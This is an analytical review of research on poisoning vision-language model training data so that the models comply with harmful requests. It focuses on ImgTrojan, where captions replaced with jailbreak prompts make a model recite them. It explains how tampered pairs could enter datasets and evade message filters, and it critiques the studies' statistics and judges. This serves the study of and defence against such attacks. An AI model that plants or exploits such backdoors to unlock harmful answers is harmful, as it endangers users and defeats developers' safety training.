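# How many poisoned image–caption pairs it takes to make a vision-language model comply with unsafe requests

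## How can image–caption pairs disable a model's refusals?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by further training a chatbot's language model, which has already learned to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. In data poisoning, an attacker gets altered examples into this later training data to make the finished model behave as the attacker wants. A poisoned pair is a training image whose caption or answer the attacker has replaced or altered. The remaining examples are the clean data.

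Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *ImgTrojan*, got a vision-language model (VLM) to answer harmful requests after tampering with one image in about ten thousand. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that in text-only models the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changes as the training set grows. The first result is much more worrying if the second carries over to images, since developers train real VLMs on far more than ten thousand examples.

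### Three parts, two stages

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features. A projector, often a very small network, converts those features into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image and the user's text as one sequence and generates the answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set the pattern with a model called LLaVA. Their encoder came from CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, and their projector was a single matrix. They trained in two stages:

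- In the first stage they used 595,000 image–caption pairs from the web. Each pair became a one-turn conversation, with an instruction to describe the image briefly and the original caption as the correct answer. Only the projector changed.
- The second stage was visual instruction tuning, in which a VLM learns to follow instructions from examples of image, instruction and answer. They used 158,000 examples, and both the projector and the language model changed. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout.

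The objective is the same in both stages. Training raises the probability of the target answer, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

p(answer | image, instruction) = ∏ᵢ p(tokenᵢ | image, instruction, earlier answer tokens)

The attack works because this formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, harmless or related to the picture. If the "caption" of a beach photograph is a paragraph of instructions for misbehaving, training makes the model more likely to produce that paragraph when shown that photograph.

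*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) still describes the three-part, two-stage scheme as the prevalent one, but developers differ in which parts they train at each stage. *MobileVLM V2* (2024) trains the language model in both stages. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes first training only the projector on about 67 billion tokens, then all three parts together on about a trillion. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage that trains only the new connecting layers, using 219 million samples.

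These choices determine which weights a poisoned pair can change. Tao and colleagues tested this with 92 poisoned images among 9,198, using a role-play jailbreak prompt (text that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). The model gave harmful answers to 83.5% of test requests when the projector and the whole language model were trainable, 65.2% when only four middle layers of the language model were trainable, and 22.3% when only the projector was. The original LLaVA, with no poisoning, gave harmful answers to 21.6%, so a poisoned caption used only in a projector-only training stage probably has little effect. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of planted behaviours in VLMs, reports that fine-tuning almost any major component can plant one of them. The two findings need not conflict, because the benchmark covers five kinds of behaviour and jailbreaking is only one of them.

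### Where refusals come from

After pretraining, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency later by training the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) notes that vision-language models typically inherit it from their language model and get little safety training of their own, because unsafe image data is harder to collect than unsafe text.

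A VLM's internal activations show that it inherits refusal behavior from its language model. A "refusal direction" is the difference between a language model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it accepts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that removing this direction from the activations can make a model refuse less, and amplifying it can make the model refuse even harmless prompts. D'Incà and colleagues computed such directions from text alone and used them to steer three VLMs that were captioning images. At most layers, the steered models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones. The separation was rough, and at one layer of Google's Gemma 3 the model also refused 96.4% of the safe queries. Still, the directions learned from text carried over to images, which suggests that refusals of text and images share a mechanism in the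 language model, the part that visual instruction tuning changes.

Training a language model to handle images can weaken its refusals even without an attacker. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turned Llama-2-Chat, a language model with thorough safety training, into a VLM using LLaVA's data, after removing everything that classifiers flagged as unsafe. The rate of harmful answers on text-only tests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On tests with images, which the original model could not take, the rate was 96.2%. An experimenter who had added a few poisoned pairs to that training data and tested the model only afterwards could have wrongly blamed those pairs for the harmful answers.

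### How tampered pairs get in

Web-scale image–caption sets are mostly lists of links. LAION-5B, one of the best known, pairs image links from the web archive Common Crawl with the alt text that page authors wrote. Its cleaned successor holds about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a later collection, DataComp CommonPool, which also draws on Common Crawl and distributes links instead of images. People who train on these sets download the images later, and by then some of the web domains have expired.

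Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought enough of those lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none. A buyer can serve different images from a lapsed domain but cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the published list. Some attacks need only the images. In the paper's simulation, swapping 1,000 images behind unaltered captions made a CLIP model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. An attack like that of Tao and colleagues would not work this way, because it puts the malicious text in the caption. Someone who publishes their own web page controls both the image and its alt text, but cannot be sure that a crawler will collect the page or that the pair will survive filtering.

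Some developers also rewrite the captions they collect. For Qwen3-VL, a captioning model replaced web captions with fuller descriptions. It took the original text as input, so a planted caption would be unlikely to survive word for word, but some of its content might remain.

Tao and colleagues envisaged a shorter route, uploading poisoned pairs to the instruction datasets that researchers share. Large open collections draw on many such uploads. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) merged more than 200 public datasets from Hugging Face, GitHub, Google Drive and project websites into 24 million samples. They cleaned the data automatically, and human reviewers audited random samples. Random audits can find common faults but are likely to miss rare ones. If ten of 24 million samples were poisoned, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing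 even one.

The attacker considered here can add or alter some training pairs but cannot see the model's weights or change the training procedure. *BackdoorVLM* calls this a data-level attack, as opposed to a training-level attack by someone who runs the fine-tuning and releases a compromised model. A training-level attacker can give each poisoned example any weight, so the number of examples is nearly meaningless, whereas in a data-level attack a poisoned pair has the same weight as any other pair. Research on both kinds of attack is still fairly limited. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulated 65 works, of which 11 dealt with attacks on training.

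### Hidden switch or broken brake

Poisoned pairs can cause two different kinds of failure. In one, the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which is an image, image pattern or phrase that switches on the planted behaviour. Tao and colleagues used particular photographs as triggers, replacing their captions with a jailbreak prompt. At test time, the attacker shows the model one of these photographs and asks for a description, and the model outputs the jailbreak prompt. The attacker then makes the harmful request, with the jailbreak already in the conversation even though the attacker never typed it.

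In the other failure, the model no longer refuses unsafe requests, whatever image comes with them. An ordinary safety test will reveal this failure but will miss a trigger the tester does not know about.

Two measurements help distinguish a hidden switch from a complete loss of refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test requests on which the model does what the attacker wanted, which here means giving a harmful answer. Baseline compliance is the percentage of harmful requests the model answers without the trigger or without any poisoning. The ASR with the trigger is high in both cases, but compliance without the trigger is low if the model has a hidden switch and high if it has lost its refusals altogether.

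*BackdoorVLM* shows that an attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading without the model's compliance rates before poisoning and without the trigger. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 32.3% of requests with one of the image triggers, but it also complied with 26.1% without the trigger, and the clean model had complied with 35.6%. A text trigger did control whether the model complied, with rates of 99.7% when it was present and 0.0% when it was absent.

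Training on clean data can also raise or lower the baseline. It rose steeply in Lee and colleagues' experiments but fell in Tao and colleagues', from 21.6% for the original LLaVA to 8.8% after fine-tuning on unpoisoned captions. The best comparison is therefore a model given the same training without the poisoned data.

ASR also depends on the test questions and on the judge, the model or rule that labels each response harmful or safe. Tao and colleagues measured ASR only on requests for which at least one baseline attack had already succeeded. Their judge was GPT-3.5, which agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample, while Lee and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Because of these differences, a gap of a few percentage points between two papers means very little.

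### Share or number

The poison count, k, is the number of poisoned examples in the training set. The poison fraction is k/n, where n is the total number of training examples. Tao and colleagues' dataset statistics list 92 poisoned images out of 9,198 as "0.01%", but the correct figure is 1%. A single poisoned image would be about 0.01%.

Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on poisoning the pretraining of language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. The percentage could matter because every clean example also changes the weights, and enough of them might dilute or overwrite the poison. But clean data hardly ever contains the attacker's trigger, so training on more of it does little to directly change what the model has learned about the trigger. This is a reason to count poisoned examples instead. The argument is weaker when the attack is meant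 to remove the model's refusals altogether, since any clean example of a refusal directly counteracts the poison.

Suppose 10 poisons are just enough in a training set of 1,000. The two hypotheses then predict:

| Training examples | Poisons needed if the fraction decides | Poisons needed if the count decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The number of poisons needed could also fall between the values in the columns. If it grows as n to the power α, then α is 1 under the fraction hypothesis and 0 under the count hypothesis. If the last row required 100 poisons, α would be one half.

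Many poisoning experiments cannot separate the effect of poison count from that of poison fraction, because they vary the number of poisons while keeping the training set the same size. With 10,000 training examples, going from 10 poisons to 100 also raises the fraction from 0.1% to 1%. A dose-response curve of attack success rate (ASR) therefore has the same shape whether it is plotted against count or fraction. More runs or finer steps do not help. Separating the two effects requires changing the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisons fixed.

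A proper test of whether the count or the fraction of poisoned pairs matters enlarges a single dataset with more clean data of the same kind and leaves the poisoned pairs unchanged. Comparing two different datasets is a poor substitute because their contents differ as well as their sizes. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, poisoned CLIP models to make them mislabel one chosen image. The attack worked 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs in a set of 3 million, and 20% of the time with 15 in a different set of 15 million. The fraction hypothesis predicts equal success, since the fraction was one in a million in both sets, and the count hypothesis predicts at least as much success in the larger set, which had five times as many poisoned pairs. The drop could be due to the larger number of pictures and captions or to differences in what they contained.

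## How did one image in about ten thousand unlock a model?

The one-image claim comes from ImgTrojan, an experiment by Tao and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong. They posted a preprint in March 2024, and NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, published a revised version in April 2025.

### From caption to jailbreak

The attacker leaves a photograph unaltered but replaces its caption with a jailbreak prompt. When the attacker later asks the model to describe that photograph, the model recites the prompt. The recited prompt can then affect the model's answer to the harmful request that follows, much as if the attacker had typed the prompt.

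The poisoned pair teaches the model to caption a photograph with a jailbreak prompt, and contains no harmful request or harmful answer. The model was already vulnerable to such prompts. When Tao and colleagues typed one of their jailbreak prompts into the original, unpoisoned model along with the harmful requests, it gave harmful answers 48.6% of the time. An attacker who can type that prompt has little need to poison the model, but poisoning hides the prompt from a filter that scans users' messages for known jailbreaks. Those messages contain only a photograph, a request for a description and a question. The question is still harmful on its face, and a filter that also checked the model's replies would find the jailbreak prompt in the first reply.

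For the poisoned image, training looks for the weights that make the jailbreak prompt most probable:

θ* = arg max_θ p_θ(J | x_img, x_des)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J for the jailbreak prompt, x_img for the poisoned image and x_des for the instruction to describe it. The attacker never has to compute this, because the developer's training maximises the log-probability of every target text in the set:

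Σ_clean log p_θ(caption | image, instruction) + Σ_poisoned log p_θ(J | image, instruction)

With one poisoned image, the second sum is a tiny part of the total, but no term in the first sum pairs that image with a different caption.

### The experiment

Tao and colleagues worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, a successor to Liu and colleagues' LLaVA. Their data came from LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, and consisted of just over 10,000 images with descriptions written by OpenAI's GPT-4V. They used 9,198 images for training and kept 1,023 for testing. The training descriptions average 976 characters and run up to 2,767, so a paragraph-long jailbreak prompt would not stand out by its length.

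The researchers took two jailbreak prompts from a public website, after checking that each worked when typed. The role-play prompt tells the model to act as the opposite of its usual self. The fictional-character prompt tells it to answer from a character's point of view. For each combination of prompt and number of poisoned images, the researchers built a new training set, chose at random which captions to replace, and fine-tuned a model on that set.

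The fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W. The model then uses W + BA. This takes little enough computation that four consumer graphics cards were enough, according to the notes Tao and colleagues released with their code. The training changed both the language model and the projector, as LLaVA's own instruction tuning does.

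According to the preprint, each image appeared four times in every pass through the training data, each time with a slightly different wording of the instruction to describe it. One poisoned image therefore produced four poisoned training examples per pass, so the model did not learn the jailbreak prompt from a single example. The fraction of poisoned data stayed the same because the clean images also appeared four times.

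The timing of the poisoning may also matter. The released code includes a separate, "potentially more challenging" setting that starts from a LLaVA model without instruction tuning, which implies that the standard attack started from the finished model. That model had already trained on more than a million image–text pairs. So the poisoned image was one of 9,198 in a short extra round of fine-tuning. The result might differ if a developer mixed the same image into the full training data.

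### Where the 51.2 points come from

With one poisoned image and the role-play prompt, the model gave harmful answers to 60.0% of the test requests. A model with the same fine-tuning but unaltered captions did so for 8.8%. Tao and colleagues report this 51.2-point difference in their introduction. The original LLaVA-1.5, which had no extra fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 21.6%, so the increase over that model is 38.4 points.

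The larger number correctly measures the effect of the poisoned caption. The smaller one is closer to what an attacker would care about, which is how much more often the poisoned model complies with unsafe requests than the model anyone can download. Tao and colleagues switch between the two baselines, using 8.8% for the headline result but 21.6% for 92 poisoned images, where they report a lead of 61.9 points (83.5% minus 21.6%).

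The headline also belongs to the better of the two prompts. With the fictional-character prompt, one poisoned image produced no harmful answers at all.

There is a bigger problem with the 60.0%, which is that it probably rests on five answers. Tao and colleagues do not say how many answers they collected per model, but their percentages fit five test requests for each poisoned image:

- With one poisoned image, GPT-3.5 as the judge gave 60.0% and Llama Guard 3, a second judge, gave 80.0%. Those are 3 and 4 out of 5.
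- With five images, Llama Guard's figures for the two prompts were 68.0% and 4.0%, or 17 and 1 out of 25.
- With nine images, its figure for the role-play prompt was 60.0%, or 27 out of 45. On the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 its figures were 8.9% and 15.6%, or 4 and 7 out of 45.

Some of GPT-3.5's percentages fit 24 or 44 answers instead, as if one answer had gone unlabelled.

If this reading is right, the reported 60.0% is three harmful answers out of five, which is too few to justify the decimal place. It is still evidence of an effect. If the answers are independent, a model with a true rate of 8.8% would give three or more harmful answers in five only about 0.6% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 21.6% would do so about 7% of the time. But a 95% confidence interval for three out of five runs from about 15% to 95%. Even that is too narrow as a guide to what one poisoned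 image does in general, because all five answers came from one image and one fine-tuned model. The experiment supports the claim that one image can work, but provides very little evidence about how often.

### Percentages a hundred times too small

The mislabelling of 92 images as 0.01% runs through the published paper's whole dataset table:

| Poisoned images out of 9,198 | Actual share | Label in the published table |
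|---|---|---|
| 92 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 0.098% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.054% | 0.0005% |
| 1 | 0.011% | 0.0001% |

The labels are proportions with percent signs mistakenly added. The preprint has the same rows with the correct labels of 1%, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, so the mistake came in during revision. The published results table correctly lists the proportions without percent signs. The labels can't be right as printed, because 0.0001% of 9,198 images is less than a hundredth of an image.

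Later work also fits the corrected figures. In *EntropyScan*, a method for detecting tampered VLMs, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained ImgTrojan models on 9,198 samples and reported 0.01% as the lowest poisoning rate across the attacks they tested. The published labels understate the amount of poison used in the attack by a factor of 100.

### The model acts on its own words

If the jailbreak works through the model's description of the photograph, the photograph should have little effect when the attacker skips that step. Tao and colleagues skipped it in a test with 92 poisoned images, sending a poisoned photograph and the harmful request together. Harmful answers fell from 83.5% to 20.3% with the role-play prompt and from 28.1% to 0.4% with the fictional-character prompt. Most of the effect therefore depends on the model first writing out the jailbreak prompt.

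Another test also suggests that the model was recalling the prompts more or less intact, because the photographs worked about as well as the text they stood for. Typing the role-play prompt into the model poisoned with it produced harmful answers 81.2% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the photographs. For the fictional-character prompt, the rates were 22.4% when typed and 28.1% with the photographs.

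The same test shows that the fine-tuning changed how the model reacted to the prompts themselves. On the original LLaVA-1.5, typing the role-play prompt worked 48.6% of the time and typing the fictional-character prompt 69.2%. After poisoning with the role-play prompt, the role-play rate rose to 81.2% and the fictional-character rate dropped to 12.2%. That drop doesn't fit Tao and colleagues' statement that attacks using a different prompt stay at their unpoisoned levels. The captioning data might explain part of it, as fine-tuning on clean captions also made LLaVA answer fewer harmful requests. The rise is more puzzling, because the training taught the model to write the role-play prompt but never showed it obeying one.

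The attack relies on the model treating its own earlier words as a user's instructions. At the same poison fraction, the role-play prompt drew harmful answers 23.1% of the time from Qwen-VL-Chat, which puts special markers around each speaker's turn, and 83.5% of the time from LLaVA. With the fictional-character prompt, the two models had similar rates, at 30.1% and 28.1%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the markers help the model distinguish a jailbreak prompt it wrote from one the user supplied. That could explain the first result but not the second, and the comparison is loose because they tested Qwen-VL-Chat on different harmful requests.

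### Which layers hold the association

Somewhere in its weights, the poisoned model must store the link between a photograph and a jailbreak prompt. Tao and colleagues looked for it by letting training change only part of the model. Their full results with 92 poisoned images, asking for a description first, were:

| Part that training could change | ASR, role-play prompt | ASR, fictional-character prompt |
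|---|---|---|
| Projector and whole language model | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| Projector only | 22.3% | 8.8% |
| First four language-model layers | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| Middle four layers | 65.2% | 62.7% |
| Last four layers | 44.9% | 31.6% |

The projector-only results are about the same as the baselines of 21.6% for the original model and 8.8% for the model tuned on clean captions. This makes sense, because the projector would have to produce vectors that make a frozen language model output a particular paragraph for the poisoned images, without disrupting the conversion of thousands of others. The projector's size may also matter, since LLaVA-1.5's has only two layers.

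Tao and colleagues conclude that the middle and last layers of the language model matter most. The table supports this for the middle layers, but the evidence for the last layers is less clear, because training the first four layers worked just as well as training the last four with the role-play prompt. With the fictional-character prompt, training only the middle layers worked more than twice as well as training everything, and the paper doesn't explain why. The experiment identifies layers that can learn the association when the rest of the model is frozen. Training the whole model might spread the association differently.

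Ge and colleagues found the clearest trace of tampering somewhere else, in the language model's first layer. They showed clean images to poisoned and unpoisoned models and measured how evenly each model spread its attention over the parts of the image. Their measure was the Tsallis entropy, which for the setting they chose is

H = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of the image attention that goes to part j. H is 0 if all the attention goes to one part, and approaches 1 as the model spreads it evenly over many. Poisoned and unpoisoned models differed most in the first layer. This need not conflict with the results for the middle layers, because the layer where a side effect is easiest to measure may not be the layer that stores the association. Ge and colleagues do not report how often their retrained ImgTrojan models gave harmful answers, so their work is not a replication of the 60.0%.

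### Other captions hardly changed

A model that recited jailbreak prompts for ordinary photographs would soon attract attention. Tao and colleagues checked for this with two captioning scores, BLEU and CIDEr, which measure how closely the wording of a model's captions matches reference captions. They also asked the models 1,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of answering questions about images. The first three columns of results below are for the original model, the model tuned on clean captions, and the model with one image poisoned with the role-play prompt:

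| Measure | Original LLaVA-1.5 | Tuned on clean captions | One poisoned image | 92 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.87 | 6.81 | 6.64 | 6.77 |
| CIDEr | 4.59 | 6.91 | 7.72 | 7.13 |
| VQAv2 score | 48.3 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 44.6 |

Fine-tuning on captions noticeably improved the model's captions and made it worse at answering questions. Poisoning made almost no further difference. With 92 poisoned images, the fictional-character prompt lowered the captioning scores a little more, to 6.47 and 5.67, but with one image it again had hardly any effect. A developer who compared these scores with those from a clean training run would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

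### Why one example can be enough

The trigger in this attack is the training image itself. LLaVA's vision encoder stays frozen, so the same image file produces the same numerical features at test time as it did in training. The model therefore only has to memorise one exception, rather than learn a rule that covers new images. Carlini and Terzis make a similar distinction for CLIP between poisoning that targets one image and a backdoor patch that has to work on any image an attacker adds it to.

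Chen, Liu and colleagues saw the practical difference in face recognition in 2017. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, they made a network identify chosen inputs as a person of the attacker's choice. When the trigger was a single image or slightly varied copies of it, they needed only five poisoned examples among about 600,000. That is about one in 120,000, a far smaller share than ImgTrojan's one in 9,198. When the trigger was a pattern that had to work on many different faces, they needed around 50.

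Their network only had to learn a label, while LLaVA has to reproduce a whole paragraph. But LLaVA generates that paragraph one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. The image matters most at the start, when LLaVA must produce the first words of the jailbreak prompt instead of something like "The image shows". After that, the words it has already written are a strong cue for the next ones.

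Training also pushes hardest on exactly those surprising opening words. A language model gives every possible next token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities. For the correct token, the effect of its score on the training objective is

∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p

If the model gives the first word of a normal caption a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1. It gives the first word of a jailbreak prompt a probability near 0, so the push is nearly 1. A poisoned example can therefore change the model more than a typical clean one, until the model learns it and the push shrinks.

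Experiments on text-only models suggest that a model can memorise a passage after only a few exposures. Orhan (2023) found that most of the language models he tested could recall a text almost perfectly after three exposures, while the poisoned image appeared four times in each pass. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) report that a model's training loss changed in a way that suggested it had memorised exam questions after training on each of them once.

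A model can find it harder to use what it memorised from an image when it is tested in another form, such as text. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on either one image or one written description of each persona in a set. The models did markedly worse when tested in the form they had not trained on. ImgTrojan avoids this problem because the attacker shows the model the same image and asks for the same kind of description as in training.

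Orhan's results also give a reason for doubt, because precise memories faded quickly as the models trained on new examples. In ImgTrojan, many or very few clean captions could follow the last appearance of the poisoned one, depending on how the training data was shuffled. With 92 poisoned images, some are almost certain to come near the end, but whether a single image does is partly a matter of luck.

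## Does success rise with the number of poisoned images?

Whether ImgTrojan works better with more poisoned images depends on which model judges the answers. Tao and colleagues used two judges, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. With the role-play prompt, the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of poisoned images when GPT-3.5 is the judge, and falls when Llama Guard is. The table shows both judges' figures for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The number of answers in each row is inferred from the percentages.

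| Poisoned images out of 9,198 | Probable number of answers | Role-play, GPT-3.5 | Role-play, Llama Guard | Fictional character, GPT-3.5 | Fictional character, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 25 | 62.5% | 68.0% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 45 | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 92 | 460 | 83.5% | 44.6% | 28.1% | 23.0% |

For the role-play prompt, neither judge's figures show a real trend between one and nine images. GPT-3.5's figures hardly change. Llama Guard's drop from 80.0% to 60.0%, but the 80.0% is probably four answers out of five, so one different answer would have made it 60.0%.

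Pooling the first three rows gives similar success rates from both judges, about 62% by GPT-3.5 and 64% by Llama Guard. Between nine images and 92, the two rates move in opposite directions. If the answers were independent, chance would rarely produce either change.

The judges' results agree for the fictional-character prompt. With up to nine poisoned images, there is no sign that the poison had any effect, since even a model tuned on clean captions gave harmful answers to 8.8% of requests, as judged by GPT-3.5. With 92 poisoned images, the attack works about a quarter of the time.

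The judges also agree that the role-play attack has an effect, but they disagree about how that effect changes with the number of poisoned images. When the original LLaVA answered plain harmful requests, Llama Guard labelled 0.9% of its answers as harmful and GPT-3.5 labelled 21.6%. Measured from those baselines, the increase falls from 79 points with one poisoned image to 44 with 92 images according to Llama Guard, but rises from 38 to 62 according to GPT-3.5.

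### The judges cannot both be right about 92 images

At 92 images with the role-play prompt, the rates from GPT-3.5 and Llama Guard are 38.9 points apart. Both judges labelled the same answers, so they disagreed on at least 38.9% of them. The disagreement is higher if Llama Guard also flagged some answers that GPT-3.5 passed.

Tao and colleagues defend their use of GPT-3.5 as a judge partly by citing its 91% agreement with human labels on a random sample. If GPT-3.5 and Llama Guard were each wrong on only 9% of the 92-image model's answers, they would disagree on at most 18% of them. They disagreed on at least 38.9%, so one of them must have been wrong on at least 19%. It is also unclear which judge the human check covered, because the main text attributes the 91% to GPT-3.5 and an appendix attributes it to Llama Guard.

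The other number is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 between the two judges, over the experiments in the table. Alpha compares the disagreement between judges with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

For harmful-or-safe labels, D_observed is the share of answers on which the judges differ, and D_expected is the share on which they would differ if someone shuffled all the labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Conventionally, 0.80 or higher is good, and a value between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions.

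The two rates imply that alpha is at most about 0.16 for the 92-image role-play model alone, which produced the paper's best result. The judges labelled 64% of its answers harmful on average, so D_expected is 2 × 0.64 × 0.36, or about 0.46, and D_observed is at least 0.389. The overall alpha of 0.75 can only come from the other models, including several whose answers both judges labelled almost entirely safe.

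The alpha of 0.75 is also hard to reconcile with the inferred numbers of answers. If the 92-image models supplied 460 answers each, they would dominate the pool, and alpha over all the answers in the table could not exceed about 0.61. If every row counted equally, the maximum would be about 0.80. Either Tao and colleagues gave the smaller tests more weight when they calculated alpha, or they included other answers, or the inferred numbers are wrong.

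### What is known about judges like these

An average can hide this kind of failure because a judge's reliability varies with the model whose answers it labels. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, measured how well a GPT-4.1-mini judge agreed with people, using Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.738 on answers from one of Google's Gemini 2.5 models and −0.002 on answers from Qwen3-8B. A poisoned model that has just recited a role-play prompt may well write answers unlike those of the other models in a sample, so agreement across the whole sample is weak evidence of how accurately a judge labels that model's answers.

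Reversals like the one in the table have appeared before. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a text-only attack on two Anthropic models. Its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but the order reversed with a ChatGPT judge, to 64% and 36%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on individual answers and warns against treating any single judge's ASR as the truth.

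Research on judges offers mixed evidence about which of these two to believe. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts. An earlier version of Llama Guard had the lowest false-alarm rate, but it agreed with the experts only about 80% of the time, against 88% for GPT-4. The low false-alarm rate is consistent with Llama Guard's 0.9% for the original LLaVA, and suggests that some of the answers counted in GPT-3.5's 21.6% were harmless.

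*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) points the other way. Using 596 answers with human labels, it measured precision (the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged). A safety classifier trained for the task flagged too much, with a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The effect on a reported success rate is

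measured ASR = true ASR × recall / precision

At 92 images, GPT-3.5 gave a rate nearly twice as high as Llama Guard's. One would expect a lower rate from GPT-3.5 because it is a general chat model. If half of all answers were truly harmful, the classifier would give a rate of about 58% and the worst chat model less than 4%.

The gap between GPT-3.5's and Llama Guard's figures changes from test to test, so no fixed correction would reconcile them. When Tao and colleagues typed the fictional-character prompt into the original model, GPT-3.5 gave 69.2% and Llama Guard gave 68.5%. When they typed the role-play prompt into the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, GPT-3.5 gave 85.7% and Llama Guard gave 97.4%. The gap at 92 images may be large because GPT-3.5's instructions defined harm to include anything that breaks ethical standards. An answer in the voice of the role-play character could be offensive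 without giving the user any real help, and a classifier with narrower categories might not flag it. This is a guess, and people would have to read the 460 answers to test it.

The choice of judge also affects the evidence for a claim about how the attack works. Tao and colleagues originally expected typed jailbreak prompts to set an upper limit on their attack's success, since some of the prompt might get lost between image and text. By GPT-3.5's labels, the 92-image model beat the typed role-play prompt 83.5% to 48.6%, which they attribute to "unique cross-modal interactions". By Llama Guard's labels, the lead is only five points, 44.6% to 39.6%, and a gap that small hardly needs a special explanation.

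### More images also means more triggers

In ImgTrojan, each poisoned photograph is its own trigger, and the test uses the same photographs that the model trained on. The 92-image model therefore has 92 triggers with one poisoned image each. Because the number of images per trigger never changes, the dose-response curve doesn't show how many examples it takes to teach a model one thing, as such a curve normally would.

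This makes it less surprising that success stays flat between one and nine images. If the model memorises each photograph separately, adding a second gives the attacker another image that can trigger the jailbreak but does little to make the first more effective. The additional images can still help indirectly, because they all have the same jailbreak prompt as their caption and so give the model more training in producing it.

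The fictional-character results suggest that this indirect help sometimes matters, since the attack sometimes worked with 92 images but never with nine. The paper reports only the rate of harmful answers, not how often each model recited the prompt, so its results don't show whether the model with nine images failed to recite the prompt or recited it and then refused the request. Even with 92 images, typing the prompt produced harmful answers only 22.4% of the time, so perfect recitation would not have made the attack much stronger.

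Measuring how success depends on the number of examples per trigger would require repeating one photograph, or varying it slightly, and testing only that photograph. The closest experiment at such small numbers is in *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), where the triggers are ordinary words in the user's text. The attack was tested on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, with 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 poisoned samples, and its success rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. ImgTrojan's role-play curve is flat in this range. But the attack did not target refusals, so we can't infer from it how many examples a jailbreak needs.

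### How many questions did the one-image model answer?

Neither the paper nor the notes that Tao and colleagues released with their code give the number of test requests per model or mention random seeds or repeated runs. The training files are named only after the jailbreak prompt and the poison fraction, which suggests that each combination had one random choice of photographs and probably one fine-tuned model.

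The main evidence that each photograph got about five requests is that the percentages are so round. With a large test set, the digit after the decimal point would be roughly random. All four of Llama Guard's non-zero rates for one to nine images have a zero there, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000.

Tao and colleagues also tried other image-based attacks on the poisoned models, and warned that the success rates might vary a lot because few images were available. The rates were 100.0%, 0.0%, 40.0%, 50.0%, 20.0% and 20.0%. This suggests that at least some of their tests were very small, and the number of available images seems to have limited their size.

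Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for a success rate p measured on n independent answers:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For a measured rate of 60%, it gives:

| Number of answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% |

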